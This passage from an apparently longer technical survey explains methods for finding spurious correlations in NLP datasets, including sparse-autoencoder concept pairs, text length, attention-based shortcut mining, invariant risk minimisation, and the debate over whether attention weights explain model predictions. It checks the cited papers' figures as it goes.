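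A newer method takes its features from a language model's internal state. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs the texts through Llama 3.3 70B and uses a sparse autoencoder to interpret the model's internal state. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses this state as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and must be able to reconstruct the original from that list. As a result, each number tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as dogs, slang or an academic tone. Another language model labels each number by comparing phrases that activate it with phrases that don't, which gave about 61,500 labelled concepts here. The method records which concepts occur in each document, then computes the normalised PMI of every pair. It keeps high-scoring pairs whose labels differ in meaning, to leave out obvious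 ones like "dog" and "pet".

To test the method, Jiang and colleagues mixed 10 artificial texts into 990 ordinary ones from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. The artificial texts combined features that rarely occur together: Croatian with many emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions with an academic style. The method recovered these combinations. A language model asked to list unexpected correlations in the same texts found them in some runs and missed them in others, depending on the order of the texts.

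The method needs no class labels, so it can also find links between questions and answers. In the data used to train the language model Tulu-3, it found a link that few people would have thought to check, between mathematical questions and the concept "hope" in the answers. The link came from the sentence "I hope it is correct", which the data's creators had asked for as part of the answer format. After training, Tulu-3 also used this sentence in answers about programming.

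But 61,500 concepts form almost two billion pairs, so some will look strongly associated by chance. Jiang and colleagues apply no Bonferroni-style correction. Instead, they had a language model check on real data whether the concepts occurred together, and the pairs from their method did better on this check than those from the alternatives they tested. A person must still review the pairs and read examples, because the labels can be inaccurate. The list is also limited to concepts the autoencoder has learned to represent, which depend on its own training data.

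### The length of the text

Hypothesis length is a much simpler feature, but it often goes unmeasured because word lists don't include it. Gururangan and colleagues checked it in SNLI and found that half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, while about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. People seem to have written many entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses used only words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

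*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes a more extreme case. In Ax-to-Grind, a collection of about 10,000 Urdu news articles, the fake articles average 117 words and the real ones 35. The real articles were mostly short dispatches, and the fake ones came from fact-checking sites and social media. Haroon trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model from 2020, on this collection, and it reached 92.9% accuracy on held-out articles. On Notri-Fact, another Urdu collection, where real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words, the same model classified 99.7% of the articles as fake. Half of the articles were real, so its accuracy was at chance (50.1%). A model trained on Notri-Fact and tested on Ax-to-Grind reached 77.3% accuracy.

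Length is a plausible explanation. Half of the texts in Ax-to-Grind have no more than 39 tokens, so articles as long as Notri-Fact's are unusual there, and given the averages, most of the long ones must be fake. But the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a macro F1 (the average over both classes) of 0.005 for the failed transfer and argues that only a rule that ignores content could score so low. However, 0.005 fits the F1 for the "real" class alone. The macro F1 would be about 0.34, which any model gets if it labels nearly everything the same way, for whatever reason. The two collections also differ in subject, since Notri-Fact has much more about cricket and films.

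Haroon also cut every Ax-to-Grind article to 50 words and retrained the model. Accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 92.2%. The model may hardly rely on length within Ax-to-Grind, or it may still be able to use length, because the average real article is well below 50 words while many fake ones reach the limit. Cutting the articles to 20 words would have better distinguished these explanations.

The study's other two tasks add little to the case for length. Models trained on one English fake-news collection failed on another, but they read only the first 256 tokens of articles that average more than 500, so they couldn't detect most differences in length. The publisher is a more likely cause, since every real article in one of the collections comes from Reuters. For sarcasm, a model trained on forum posts transferred fairly well to tweets (an F1 of 0.64). The opposite direction can't count as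 a result, because the paper describes it as a collapse in one place and as never completed because of a technical error in another.

None of this weakens Haroon's main recommendation, that anyone who releases a dataset should publish the length of the texts for each label. This takes only two averages, though two distributions would be better, because a few very long articles can pull an average far from the typical text. Once somebody has thought of length, the z-test can be applied to "longer than 50 words" just as it can to the word "nobody".

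### "Wonderful" next to "Spielberg"

A better list of features still doesn't show which patterns are proper reasons for a label. When Friedman and colleagues ranked the patterns in IMDb by mutual information, the top of the list contained actors, ratings and running times as well as the expected adjectives and adverbs of praise and blame. The scores don't distinguish between these two kinds of pattern.

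More rigorous statistics can't separate spurious correlations from legitimate ones, because a correlation may be strong for a good reason. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" modifies the verb "ate", while in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" modifies the noun "spaghetti". Gardner and colleagues tested whether the verb and preposition alone predict which word the phrase modifies. "Have" followed by "of" predicts the noun almost perfectly, but they decline to call this an artifact because English does not attach "of" to "have" outside archaic or idiosyncratic phrases. This exception is awkward for them, since they hold that every single-feature correlation in language understanding is spurious. They could make it only because they know English.

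Gururangan and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with "animal". The word is a sign of entailment in SNLI partly because workers copied the guidelines and partly because a dog is an animal. Removing the pairs that a hypothesis-only model classifies correctly would remove some of the examples from which a model could learn that fact. Friedman and colleagues conclude that their program should supply a summary, from which someone who knows the task picks out the undesirable patterns.

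## How can a model's attention be used to find shortcuts?

Word counts describe a dataset, but they can't show whether a model trained on it uses any of the patterns. Attention weights come from the trained model itself. BERT and similar models compute them for every text anyway, so collecting them costs little, and averaging them gives a score for each word. Wang, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models*, built a three-step method on this idea. The first step uses attention to collect words that seem to matter to the model, and the other two try to separate the spurious words from the genuine ones. (They use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" interchangeably.)

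### From the words to the label

BERT represents each token as a list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in the standard version. Each layer contains several attention heads, again 12. For every token, a head compares that token with all tokens in the text and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. The weight that token i gives to token j is

a(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ / √d)

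where q and k are vectors of d numbers that the head computes from each token. The head then mixes information from all the tokens in these proportions, and the mixture goes into the new vector for token i. Training gives each head its own way of comparing tokens, so the 12 heads in a layer can distribute their weights very differently.

BERT also puts an extra token, called the classification token, at the start of every text. It doesn't stand for any word. After the last layer, the classifier computes the label probabilities from this token's vector alone, so any information it uses from a review has to reach that vector. The weights that the classification token gives to the words in the last layer are therefore an obvious place to look for shortcuts. If a model relies on "Spielberg" and "good" in "Spielberg is a good director", Wang and colleagues expect these two words to receive more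 weight than "is", "a" and "director". By the last layer, however, each word's vector also contains information from neighbouring words, which is one of several reasons to doubt that the weights show what a model relies on.

### Step 1: collecting important words

For each sentence, Wang and colleagues average the classification token's last-layer weights over the heads, so that each token has one weight a. They multiply it by the probability of the predicted label, and add a minus sign if that label is "negative":

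s = a · p(positive), if the model predicts "positive"

s = −a · p(negative), if the model predicts "negative"

A word's score is the average of s over all its occurrences. In an invented example, "Spielberg" occurs twice, with a weight of 0.20 in a sentence that the model labels positive with probability 0.9 and a weight of 0.10 in one that it labels negative with probability 0.7. The values of s are 0.18 and −0.07, so the word's score is 0.055. If "terrible" has a weight of 0.30 in a sentence that the model labels negative with probability 0.9, s is −0.27.

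A word such as "film" may receive attention in both good and bad reviews, but its score ends up near zero because contributions with opposite signs cancel. The score therefore depends on both attention and how consistently a word accompanies one predicted label, and it doesn't use the true labels. The cancelling works only if the model predicts both labels about equally often. In the Yelp dataset's restaurant reviews, "is" ranked third, possibly because most of the predictions were positive.

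The next formulas turn the average score s̄ of word t into an importance score:

I(t) = s̄(t) / Σ s̄

Î(t) = log I(t) − λ / log(1 + c(t))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, c(t) is the number of times the word occurs, and λ sets the size of a penalty for rare words, which can score very high by chance. With λ = 4 and natural logarithms, the penalty divides the importance of a word that occurs once by about 320, and that of a word that occurs 1,000 times by less than 2.

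The formula doesn't quite work as printed, because the average for "terrible" is negative and a negative number has no logarithm. If the sum over the vocabulary is positive, the formula can rank only words that lean towards "positive". Wang and colleagues' first-step list for the film-review dataset SST-2 fits that reading, since it begins with "terrific", "impeccable" and "exhilarating" and includes no criticism. But their final list for SST-2 contains "recycled" and "fallen", which sound like words from bad reviews, so their program may treat the signs differently. One solution would be to ignore the minus sign before taking the logarithm.

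The paper's text and pseudocode also give different formulas. The text divides a word's total by the number of tokens in the dataset, which favours common words, much as LMI does. The pseudocode divides it by the number of times the word occurs, which favours rare words strongly associated with one label, as PMI does. The penalty for rare words makes sense only with the pseudocode's formula.

The size of the penalty, λ, matters more than Wang and colleagues suggest. They describe the method as not very sensitive to λ, and the top 50 words for λ = 8 and λ = 10 do overlap by 92%, but the overlap between λ = 4 and λ = 10 is only 56%.

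### Step 2: comparing two datasets

A list of important words includes both "terrific" and "Spielberg". The second step compares datasets because "terrific" should be useful in all kinds of reviews, but "Spielberg" only in film reviews. Wang and colleagues apply the same model to two datasets, rescale the importance scores in each to run from 0 to 1, and subtract one dataset's scores from the other's. A word that scores much higher in one dataset than in the other is a candidate shortcut for the dataset where it scores higher.

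They trained one BERT model on the 67,349 training sentences of SST-2 and applied it to these sentences and to Yelp reviews. They trained another on 80,000 Amazon reviews of kitchen products and compared its scores on 10,000 other kitchen reviews with its scores on 10,000 electronics reviews.

This comparison can't distinguish shortcuts from genuine evidence words that are specific to one subject. "Delicious" is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive, but film reviewers seldom use it, so it is listed as a candidate shortcut along with "donuts".

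### Step 3: swapping in similar words

If "delicious" is a genuine reason for the label, replacing it with "tasty" should leave the model's predictions about as accurate as before. For each candidate word, Wang and colleagues look for near-synonyms in the dictionary WordNet, in DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia, and in a set of word vectors designed to place synonyms close together. They then copy every sentence that contains the candidate, once with each substitute, and measure the model's accuracy on the originals and the copies. If the two accuracies are close, they drop the word from the list.

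The substitutes for names are other names rather than synonyms. "Spielberg", for example, becomes "Lee", "Scott", "Cameron" or another director's name. In the paper's example, a reviewer calls Spielberg "a great spinner of a yarn" but dislikes the film. The model labels the sentence positive, but labels it negative when "Lee" or "Scott" replaces "Spielberg".

The table shows the procedure applied to three words, using invented numbers. The importance scores are absolute values so that "terrible" can have one.

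| Word | Importance in film reviews | Importance in restaurant reviews | Difference | Accuracy before and after the swap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "terrible" | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.02 | not tested | dropped in step 2 |
| "delicious" | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 92%, 91% | dropped in step 3 |
| "Spielberg" | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 90%, 76% | reported as a shortcut |

Accuracy is a poor measure for this test, because a shortcut helps the model in some sentences and misleads it in others. In Wang and colleagues' own example, replacing "Spielberg" corrects a mistake. Suppose the replacement makes ten wrong predictions correct and ten correct ones wrong. Accuracy stays the same although twenty predictions have changed, so the method drops the name from its list of possible shortcuts. Counting changed predictions would avoid the problem.

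Some swaps also make the sentence unnatural. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" changed the prediction from negative to positive, but the new text refers to keeping "loaf I made fresh", so the model may have reacted to the odd English. If a model has learned to associate all famous directors with praise, swapping one for another won't reveal it either.

### What the raters confirmed

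Nobody has a list of the true shortcuts in these datasets, so Wang and colleagues paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge the words. Each worker saw a word with several sentences that contained it and answered whether it determined the sentiment in most of them, which is close to Wang and Culotta's test for a genuine word. Three workers judged each word, and a "no" counted in favour of the method. The workers agreed well, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72 (1 would be perfect). For a batch of 25 words, workers who saw all the sentences instead of five reached the same verdict in 84% of cases.

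The table shows precision, the share of the top 50 words that the raters considered spurious.

| Dataset | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On SST-2, one of the 50 words listed using attention alone was spurious. Comparing datasets raised the count to two, and the swaps raised it to 16. The dataset comparison probably helped so little because words of praise in SST-2, such as "thought-provoking", are as unusual in restaurant reviews as directors' names. After all three steps, the raters still thought that two-thirds of the listed words did determine the sentiment.

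The perfect result for kitchen reviews is weak evidence that the method finds shortcuts. The list consists of words like "utensils", "Pyrex" and "Cuisinart", which clearly don't express a judgement, but neither do most nouns in a kitchen catalogue. Fifty such nouns picked at random would presumably also score close to 1.00, though Wang and colleagues don't report such a comparison. The raters' verdicts show how well the method removes words of praise and blame, but not whether the model uses the remaining words. Evidence for that has to come from the attention scores and the swaps.

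The Yelp list has a further problem. Wang and colleagues say they trained the model for this comparison only on SST-2, so it never saw a Yelp label. If "donuts" and "pancakes" influence its predictions, it can't have learned this from a correlation in the restaurant reviews. It may have learned the association in pretraining, or the words may resemble others in the film reviews.

### Surgeons and physicians

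A test that doesn't depend on raters uses short biographies, which a model must classify as describing a surgeon or another kind of physician. In 2020, Danish Pruthi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the female surgeons and of the male non-surgeons from the data, so gender became a strong clue to the profession. They also listed words that a proper classifier should ignore, such as "she", "his" and "mr.". Wang and colleagues used 12 of these words as the right answers.

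Their top ten contained six of the listed words: "ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he" and "his". The other four were "reviews", "been", "favorite" and "practices". The top 50 contained nine of the 12. Since the researchers knew in advance which correlation the data contained, this is better evidence than the precision scores for the reviews. Wang and colleagues mention no second collection of biographies, so the result seems to owe little to the comparison of datasets. It is also an easy case, because the data all but forced the model to use gender, and pronouns occur in nearly every biography. (Pruthi and colleagues originally used the dataset to show that training can hide such a reliance from the attention weights.)

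### What masking the words achieved

If relying on the listed words hurts a model, masking them should improve its performance on new data. Wang and colleagues masked the words in the training data, the test data or both. They found the words automatically but masked only those that the raters had confirmed, so the repair still relied on human judgment.

The gains were small. With masking in training and testing, a model trained on kitchen reviews improved from 71.5% to 72.8% on SST-2, the largest change in six such transfers. A model trained on SST-2 dropped from 84.3% to 83.7% on electronics reviews.

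They also looked at kitchen reviews that contained the masked words. Retraining with the words masked corrected about 24% of the original model's errors, but accuracy on all such reviews stayed at 99.15%. The new model must therefore have made about as many new errors as it corrected. (The paper prints the figure as 0.24 next to a column of percentages. With about 10,000 test reviews there would be fewer than 100 errors, and 0.24% of them would be less than one review.)

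For the biographies, the original model's accuracy was 99.5% for women and 94.0% for men. Masking the gender words only in training reduced the gap from 5.5 points to 0.9, but mainly because accuracy for women fell to 92.4%; accuracy for men also fell slightly. Masking them in both training and testing hardly changed overall accuracy and left a gap of 4.6 points. Neither result is a clear success. Other words in the biographies may also reveal gender, and masking a short list doesn't remove them.

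### Does attention find better words than counting?

The first step can also be done without attention. Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure with integrated gradients, which computes each token's contribution from the gradients of the model's output. After all three steps, the top 50 words had a precision of 0.34 for SST-2, compared with 0.32 using attention, and 0.60 for Yelp, compared with 0.56. These differences amount to one word in the SST-2 list and two in the Yelp list.

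Comparisons of attention with word counts give it a modest advantage. Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *MASKER*, wanted classifiers to depend less on a few keywords. Their example is a classifier for texts about the company Apple. It should not accept "I ate an apple this morning", and it should recognise a sentence about Tim Cook even if his name never appeared in training. They choose keywords in one of two ways. The attention-based score adds up the attention that a word receives from the classification token:

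s(t) = Σ over documents of [average weight of t in the document / ‖a‖]

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the vector of all the weights in the document, so that long and short documents are comparable. The score is a sum over documents, so common words tend to score higher.

The frequency-based score, a form of TF-IDF, treats all documents of one class as a single long text. It multiplies a word's relative frequency in that text, scaled to between 0.5 and 1, by log(C/C(t)), where C is the number of classes and C(t) is the number of classes that contain the word. Each word's final score is its highest across all classes. On Amazon reviews from 50 product categories, this score produced keywords such as "305" and "forerunner", while the attention-based list contained "watch" and "chips".

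The odd choices come from the formula, which can score a rare word above a category's most frequent word. With 50 categories, a word that occurs once, in a single category, scores at least 0.5 · log 50, or 1.96. The most frequent word in a category scores at most log(50/8), or 1.83, if it also occurs in seven others. Sentiment classification has only two classes, so a word that occurs in both, such as "wonderful", scores log(2/2) = 0 and could never become a keyword. The comparison therefore favours attention over only one count-based score, and PMI or the z-test would have been stronger baselines.

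During training, Moon and colleagues mask half of the keywords at random, without sorting them into genuine and spurious ones, and train the model to guess the masked words from the context. They also make copies of the texts with about 90% of the other words masked, and train the model to give every label the same probability on these copies. With BERT and keywords chosen by attention, the accuracy of a model trained on food reviews and tested on SST-2 rose from 67.6% to 80.0%, with no loss on food reviews. This gain is much larger than those from masking the words on Wang and colleagues' list, even though the method doesn't need raters.

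It is less clear that choosing keywords by attention causes the improvement. Moon and colleagues also tried random keywords. When they used only the guessing task, attention-based keywords did better in four of six transfers between review datasets, by as much as 12 points for SST-2 to food reviews. Random keywords did better in the two transfers from food reviews, by 3 and 5 points. When they used only the other task, each type of keyword did better in three transfers. Part of the benefit must come from making the model use context, whichever words the researchers mask.

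Ren and Xiong (2023), in *HuaSLIM*, made a more direct comparison. They ranked words by LMI, by attention, and by a version of LMI that replaces each count with a sum of attention weights. In this third ranking, a word scores high if it receives a lot of attention, mainly in texts with one label. They masked the top 5% of words in the training data and retrained BERT on three tasks. They tested the retrained models on datasets in which the usual clues are misleading: HANS for NLI, a modified test set for FEVER, and PAWS, which contains pairs of questions with nearly the same words. The PAWS column covers only pairs with different meanings.

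| Words masked in training | HANS | Modified FEVER | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.5% | 55.3% | 23.2% |
| by LMI | 62.7% | 56.4% | 35.7% |
| by attention | 63.5% | 57.6% | 36.4% |
| by LMI computed from attention | 64.5% | 57.4% | 37.8% |
| by LMI from attention, compared with simulated reading | 65.1% | 58.9% | 40.7% |

Attention did better than LMI on all three, but only by about one point. Ren and Xiong do not report how much these figures vary between training runs. On PAWS, masking the words at all made a bigger difference than the choice between LMI and attention.

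The method in the last row also tries to recognise genuine words without raters. Ren and Xiong compute the score once from the model's attention and once from reading times simulated by E-Z Reader, a computer model of human eye movements. They treat a word as suspect if the attention score is much higher than the reading-time score. Readers often skip short, common words such as "not", so a short reading time is weak evidence that a word is irrelevant to the label.

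### Is a stable correlation a genuine one?

Wang and colleagues' second step assumes that genuine correlations hold across datasets and that spurious ones don't. Either assumption can be wrong. A genuine reason for a label in one dataset may be useless or misleading in another. For example, "unpredictable" is praise for a thriller's plot but criticism of a car's steering. Two datasets can also share a bias. Negation words signal contradiction in both SNLI and MultiNLI, so a comparison of the two would classify "never" as genuine. Similarly, if people harass the same ethnic groups on several websites, the names of those groups will correlate with toxic comments on all of them.

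Another difficulty is that step 2, which is meant to measure stability, largely detects words that are specific to one subject rather than words whose link with the label is unstable. The step applies one model to both datasets and does not use the labels. A model that treats "Spielberg" as praise will also do so in a restaurant review that mentions him. If the name appeared often in restaurant reviews, equally in good and bad ones, it would have no correlation with the label there. It could still score high in both datasets, and the method would then drop it from the possible shortcuts as genuine. The method classes "Spielberg" as unstable mainly because restaurant reviewers hardly ever mention him.

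Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method from 2019, does use the labels. It divides the training data into "environments", for example reviews from different websites, and looks for a classifier that is right for all of them at once. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested it on text. The version they used minimises

Σₑ [ Rₑ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_w Rₑ(w · Φ)‖² ], with the gradient taken at w = 1

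Φ is the classifier's output before it becomes a probability, and Rₑ is its average error (the loss) in environment e. Multiplying the output by the number w makes the classifier more or less confident. If a slightly higher or lower w would reduce the error in an environment, the gradient isn't zero, which adds a penalty. λ sets the weight of that penalty.

Suppose a token agrees with the label in 70% of the texts in one environment and 90% in the other, and a classifier uses nothing else. Ordinary training on the combined data would make it 80% confident, which is too high for the first environment and too low for the second. The gradients in the two environments are 0.139 and −0.139, so with λ = 100 the penalty is about 3.8, which added to an error of 1.0 gives a total of 4.8. Ignoring the token and giving each label a probability of 50% gives a much lower total, with an error of 1.39 and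 no penalty. If the token instead agrees with the label 80% of the time in both environments, both gradients are zero and the classifier keeps using it. IRM then behaves like ordinary training, so it misses shared biases, as Wang and colleagues' comparison does.

Grunenwald and colleagues used agreement rates of 70% and 90% in their experiments. In one, they inserted tokens into Amazon book reviews that pointed to the label "helpful" or "unhelpful", and reversed the association in the test data. On the reversed data, ordinary training scored 11.7% and IRM scored 67.2%. On data like the training data, ordinary training scored 81.4% and IRM scored 75.8%. Across three datasets and three ways of creating the correlation, IRM gained between 7 and 58 points on the reversed data and lost between 2 and 12 on data like the training data.

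The advantage was least certain when a hidden third factor influenced both the label and the inserted text. In this case, it was 7 to 46 points in the main experiments, but ordinary training did better in all 12 combinations of dataset and label noise in the search for a good λ. Grunenwald and colleagues also chose λ by its results under shifted conditions, which developers can't do if they don't know the shift. They trained only a final layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, so a fully trained model may behave differently.

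They also used biographies from the same collection as the surgeon test. For ten pairs of professions, they made gender match the stereotype in 99% of examples in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the pattern in the test data. Average accuracy rose from 43% with ordinary training to 79% with their method. For physicians and nurses it rose from 35% to 84%, but for attorneys and paralegals it rose only from 8% to 47%, still below chance.

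In these experiments, the researchers knew the shortcut and built the environments so that its strength varied. Grunenwald and colleagues report that Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) found little benefit from IRM when they used MultiNLI's naturally occurring genres as environments. IRM worked better when they constructed environments that differed in a known bias. Someone looking for an unknown shortcut can't build such environments, and IRM wouldn't identify the shortcut anyway, because it produces a classifier rather than a list of words.

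In the experiment closest to the "Spielberg" case, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. With ordinary training, a misleading name reduced accuracy from 76% to 57%. With IRM at λ = 100, accuracy fell only from 72% to 67%, so the classifier depended less on the names but was also less accurate on reviews that contained neither. A weaker penalty, λ = 10, kept overall accuracy slightly above that of ordinary training but reduced sensitivity to misleading names by only about a fifth.

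## Do attention weights show what a model relies on?

Wang and colleagues' method starts from attention because they expect a word with a large weight to matter to the prediction. Researchers had been debating whether this is true for three years when the method was published. Most of the early evidence comes from classifiers simpler than BERT. In these classifiers, a recurrent network such as an LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer then gives each vector a weight, and a final layer computes the label from the weighted average. Attention should be easier to interpret in these models because they have only one set of weights, while BERT has 144 heads.

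### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested both ideas on film reviews, news, tweets, hospital records, question answering and SNLI.

For the first test, they compared attention with two other scores for each word. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when the word's input changes slightly. Leave-one-out deletes the word and records the change in the prediction. They compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On IMDb, the average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37, so the rankings agreed on about 69% of pairs, compared with 50%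 by chance. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, τ was only about 0.1. Leave-one-out agreed better with gradients than with attention on every dataset except SNLI.

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words, including irrelevant words whose order is noise. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should also have reduced the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. But they concede that attention might agree well with the other scores on the top few words, the ones that matter in a search for shortcuts.

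For the second test, they took a trained model, kept everything else fixed and replaced the attention weights. One way was to shuffle them at random. The other was to search for weights α′ that differ as much as possible from the original weights α but leave the prediction ŷ almost unchanged:

maximise JSD(α′, α), subject to |ŷ(α′) − ŷ(α)| ≤ 0.01

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two sets of attention weights. It is 0 if they are identical and 0.69 if they have no weighted words in common. In one negative film review, the model gave "waste" a large weight and predicted a 0.01 probability that the review was positive. Jain and Wallace found weights that emphasised "was" instead and produced the same probability. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. Jain and Wallace also found nearly opposite weights that gave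 the same prediction for many texts in the other datasets.

The structure of the model explains how this can happen. If hₜ is the vector of word t and θ contains the parameters of the final layer, the output is

ŷ = σ( Σₜ αₜ · (θ · hₜ) )

where σ turns a score into a probability. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to a score of −4.6. If θ · hₜ is about −4.6 for every word, then any weights that add up to 1 give the same answer. This is possible because a recurrent network can copy the evidence from "waste" into the vectors of all the other words. Jain and Wallace also tested models without a recurrent network, in which each vector depends on only one word. In these models, τ between attention and gradients rose to 0.65 on IMDb.

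One exception was a model that predicted diabetes from hospital records, where a few words strongly indicate the disease. When the model predicted that a patient had diabetes, changing the attention did change the prediction. Shortcuts are often words of this kind, so attention might work better for shortcuts than for ordinary predictions.

### Removing words in order of weight

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether the items with the highest attention weights are the ones the prediction depends on. They set a weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the predicted label changed. The models predicted review ratings or question topics, with five or ten classes. The main models first weigh the words in each sentence and then the sentences, and the tests were on the sentence weights.

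Removing the sentence with the highest attention weight usually affected the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two sentences tended to have similar weights. So attention contains some information about importance. But in more than four-fifths of the documents, neither removal changed the predicted label, even though the documents averaged only 4 to 16 sentences, depending on the dataset.

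Serrano and Smith then removed items in order of rank, highest first, until the label changed. A good ranking needs few removals. They compared the attention ranking with a ranking by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each attention weight. They tested 16 models whose vectors included context, some of which weighed words directly. In each of the 16, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. The attention ranking still often did better than a random order.

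The results also depended on how much context each vector contained. Decisions took longest to change in models with recurrent networks, and changed much sooner in models that mixed information only between neighbouring words. In models that did no mixing, attention did as well as gradients or better. This suggests that much of the problem is that a word's vector also contains information from other words. A large weight on "director" may reflect information that the network copied there from "Spielberg". The same problem should affect the last-layer BERT weights that Wang and colleagues use, though Serrano and Smith did not test models of that kind.

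### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter objected to Jain and Wallace's second test in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). A model's attention layer learns together with its other parts, but Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights after training, separately for each text. They didn't show that any trained model would produce the alternative weights. They also didn't measure how much attention varies between ordinary training runs, so it is hard to tell how unusual the alternatives are. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished between "an explanation" and "the explanation". If a prediction has several adequate explanations, finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

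"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed a stricter test, which trains a complete second model to imitate the first model's predictions while using different attention weights. The training objective penalises differences in predictions and rewards differences in attention, with a factor λ to balance the two. This test also produced alternative weights, so attention isn't always faithful even by its defenders' standard.

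However, such models are not always easy to find. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the procedure failed to produce different attention on question answering and NLI. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) found that alternative models were harder to obtain when the original model was also trained to guess masked words.

To find shortcuts, a developer needs a list whose top words affect the prediction, and it matters little whether attention is the only possible explanation. Serrano and Smith's removal test measures the top words' effect more directly than the search for alternative weights does. Wiegreffe and Pinter object to swapping weights, but their objections don't explain why ranking items by gradients gave smaller decisive sets than ranking them by attention.

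### Attention on tokens that mean nothing

*Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (Bai, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes another way attention weights can mislead. The weights are meant to select information for the later parts of the model, but they can also carry information themselves. For example, if an attention layer always highlights the first word of a positive review and the last word of a negative one, the later parts can predict the label from the highlighted word's position, whatever the word is.

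To show that training can lead to something similar, Bai and colleagues added the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every IMDb review, so these tokens contained no information about the label. The model computed its attention weights from the whole review but could give weight only to the review's first five tokens and the four added ones. If all nine tokens had equal weight, the four added ones would together get 44% of the attention.

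| How the model combines the weighted tokens | Reviews | "A" | "B", "C" and "D" together | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| adds them up | positive | 68.0% | 0.3% | 68.3% |
| adds them up | negative | 0.1% | 93.4% | 93.5% |
| network that takes account of position | positive | 16.1% | 0.9% | 17.0% |
| network that takes account of position | negative | 1.3% | 83.9% | 85.2% |

These are averages of ten training runs, measured on the training data. Bai and colleagues say that more than half of the attention went to the added tokens, but this is wrong for positive reviews in the second model. The difference between positive and negative reviews is stronger evidence. The attention layer had already computed the sentiment from the whole review and encoded it in which token received the attention. The pairing of tokens with sentiments was probably not arbitrary, because the vector for "A" happened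 to be slightly closer to that of "good" than to that of "bad", while the other three were closer to "bad".

Wang and colleagues' first step would fail badly on the model that adds up the tokens. "A" has a large weight in positive reviews and almost none in negative ones, so the positive and negative contributions to its score wouldn't cancel, and it would rank very high. Calculating PMI from word counts would correctly give "A" a value of zero.

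The experiment forces the model to choose among very few tokens, so the percentages won't carry over to ordinary classifiers. But Bai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that BERT gives a surprising amount of attention to commas, full stops and the marker that separates sentences. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied tasks in which only one segment of the input determines the label. They found that training can produce accurate models whose attention doesn't reliably identify that segment. Training methods that concentrate attention on fewer segments helped. Attention can also be low on words that a model uses, as in Pruthi and colleagues' work with the biographies.

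### Scores designed for the question

Bastings and Filippova argued in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) that the dispute had overlooked a simpler solution, which is to use attribution methods. People who read attention weights usually want to know which input tokens mattered most to a prediction. Attribution methods are designed to answer that question, and they account for the whole computation from input to output. Attention weights describe only one step of it, and they apply to vectors that already contain information from other tokens. Attention also provides one number per token, but Bastings and Filippova considered this a coincidence and not a reason to use it.

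The simplest attribution method uses gradients. Let xᵢ be the vector that represents token i at the input and f the model's output for a label. The gradient

gᵢ = ∇_{xᵢ} f(x)

has one number for each component of xᵢ, which a developer must reduce to a single score. One option is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared components. Another is their mean. The choice matters, because a token with the gradient (3, −3) has an L2 norm of about 4.2 but a mean of zero. A third option, gradient times input, is the product gᵢ · xᵢ, which also allows components to cancel.

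Gradients can be misleading if the output has levelled off. Suppose the output rises in step with an input x until both reach 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be zero without the input. Integrated gradients address this problem by starting from a baseline b that stands for missing information, such as a vector of zeros. The method moves from b to the actual input in m small steps and averages the gradients along the way:

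IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇_{xᵢ} f( b + (k/m)(x − b) ), with k running from 1 to m

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

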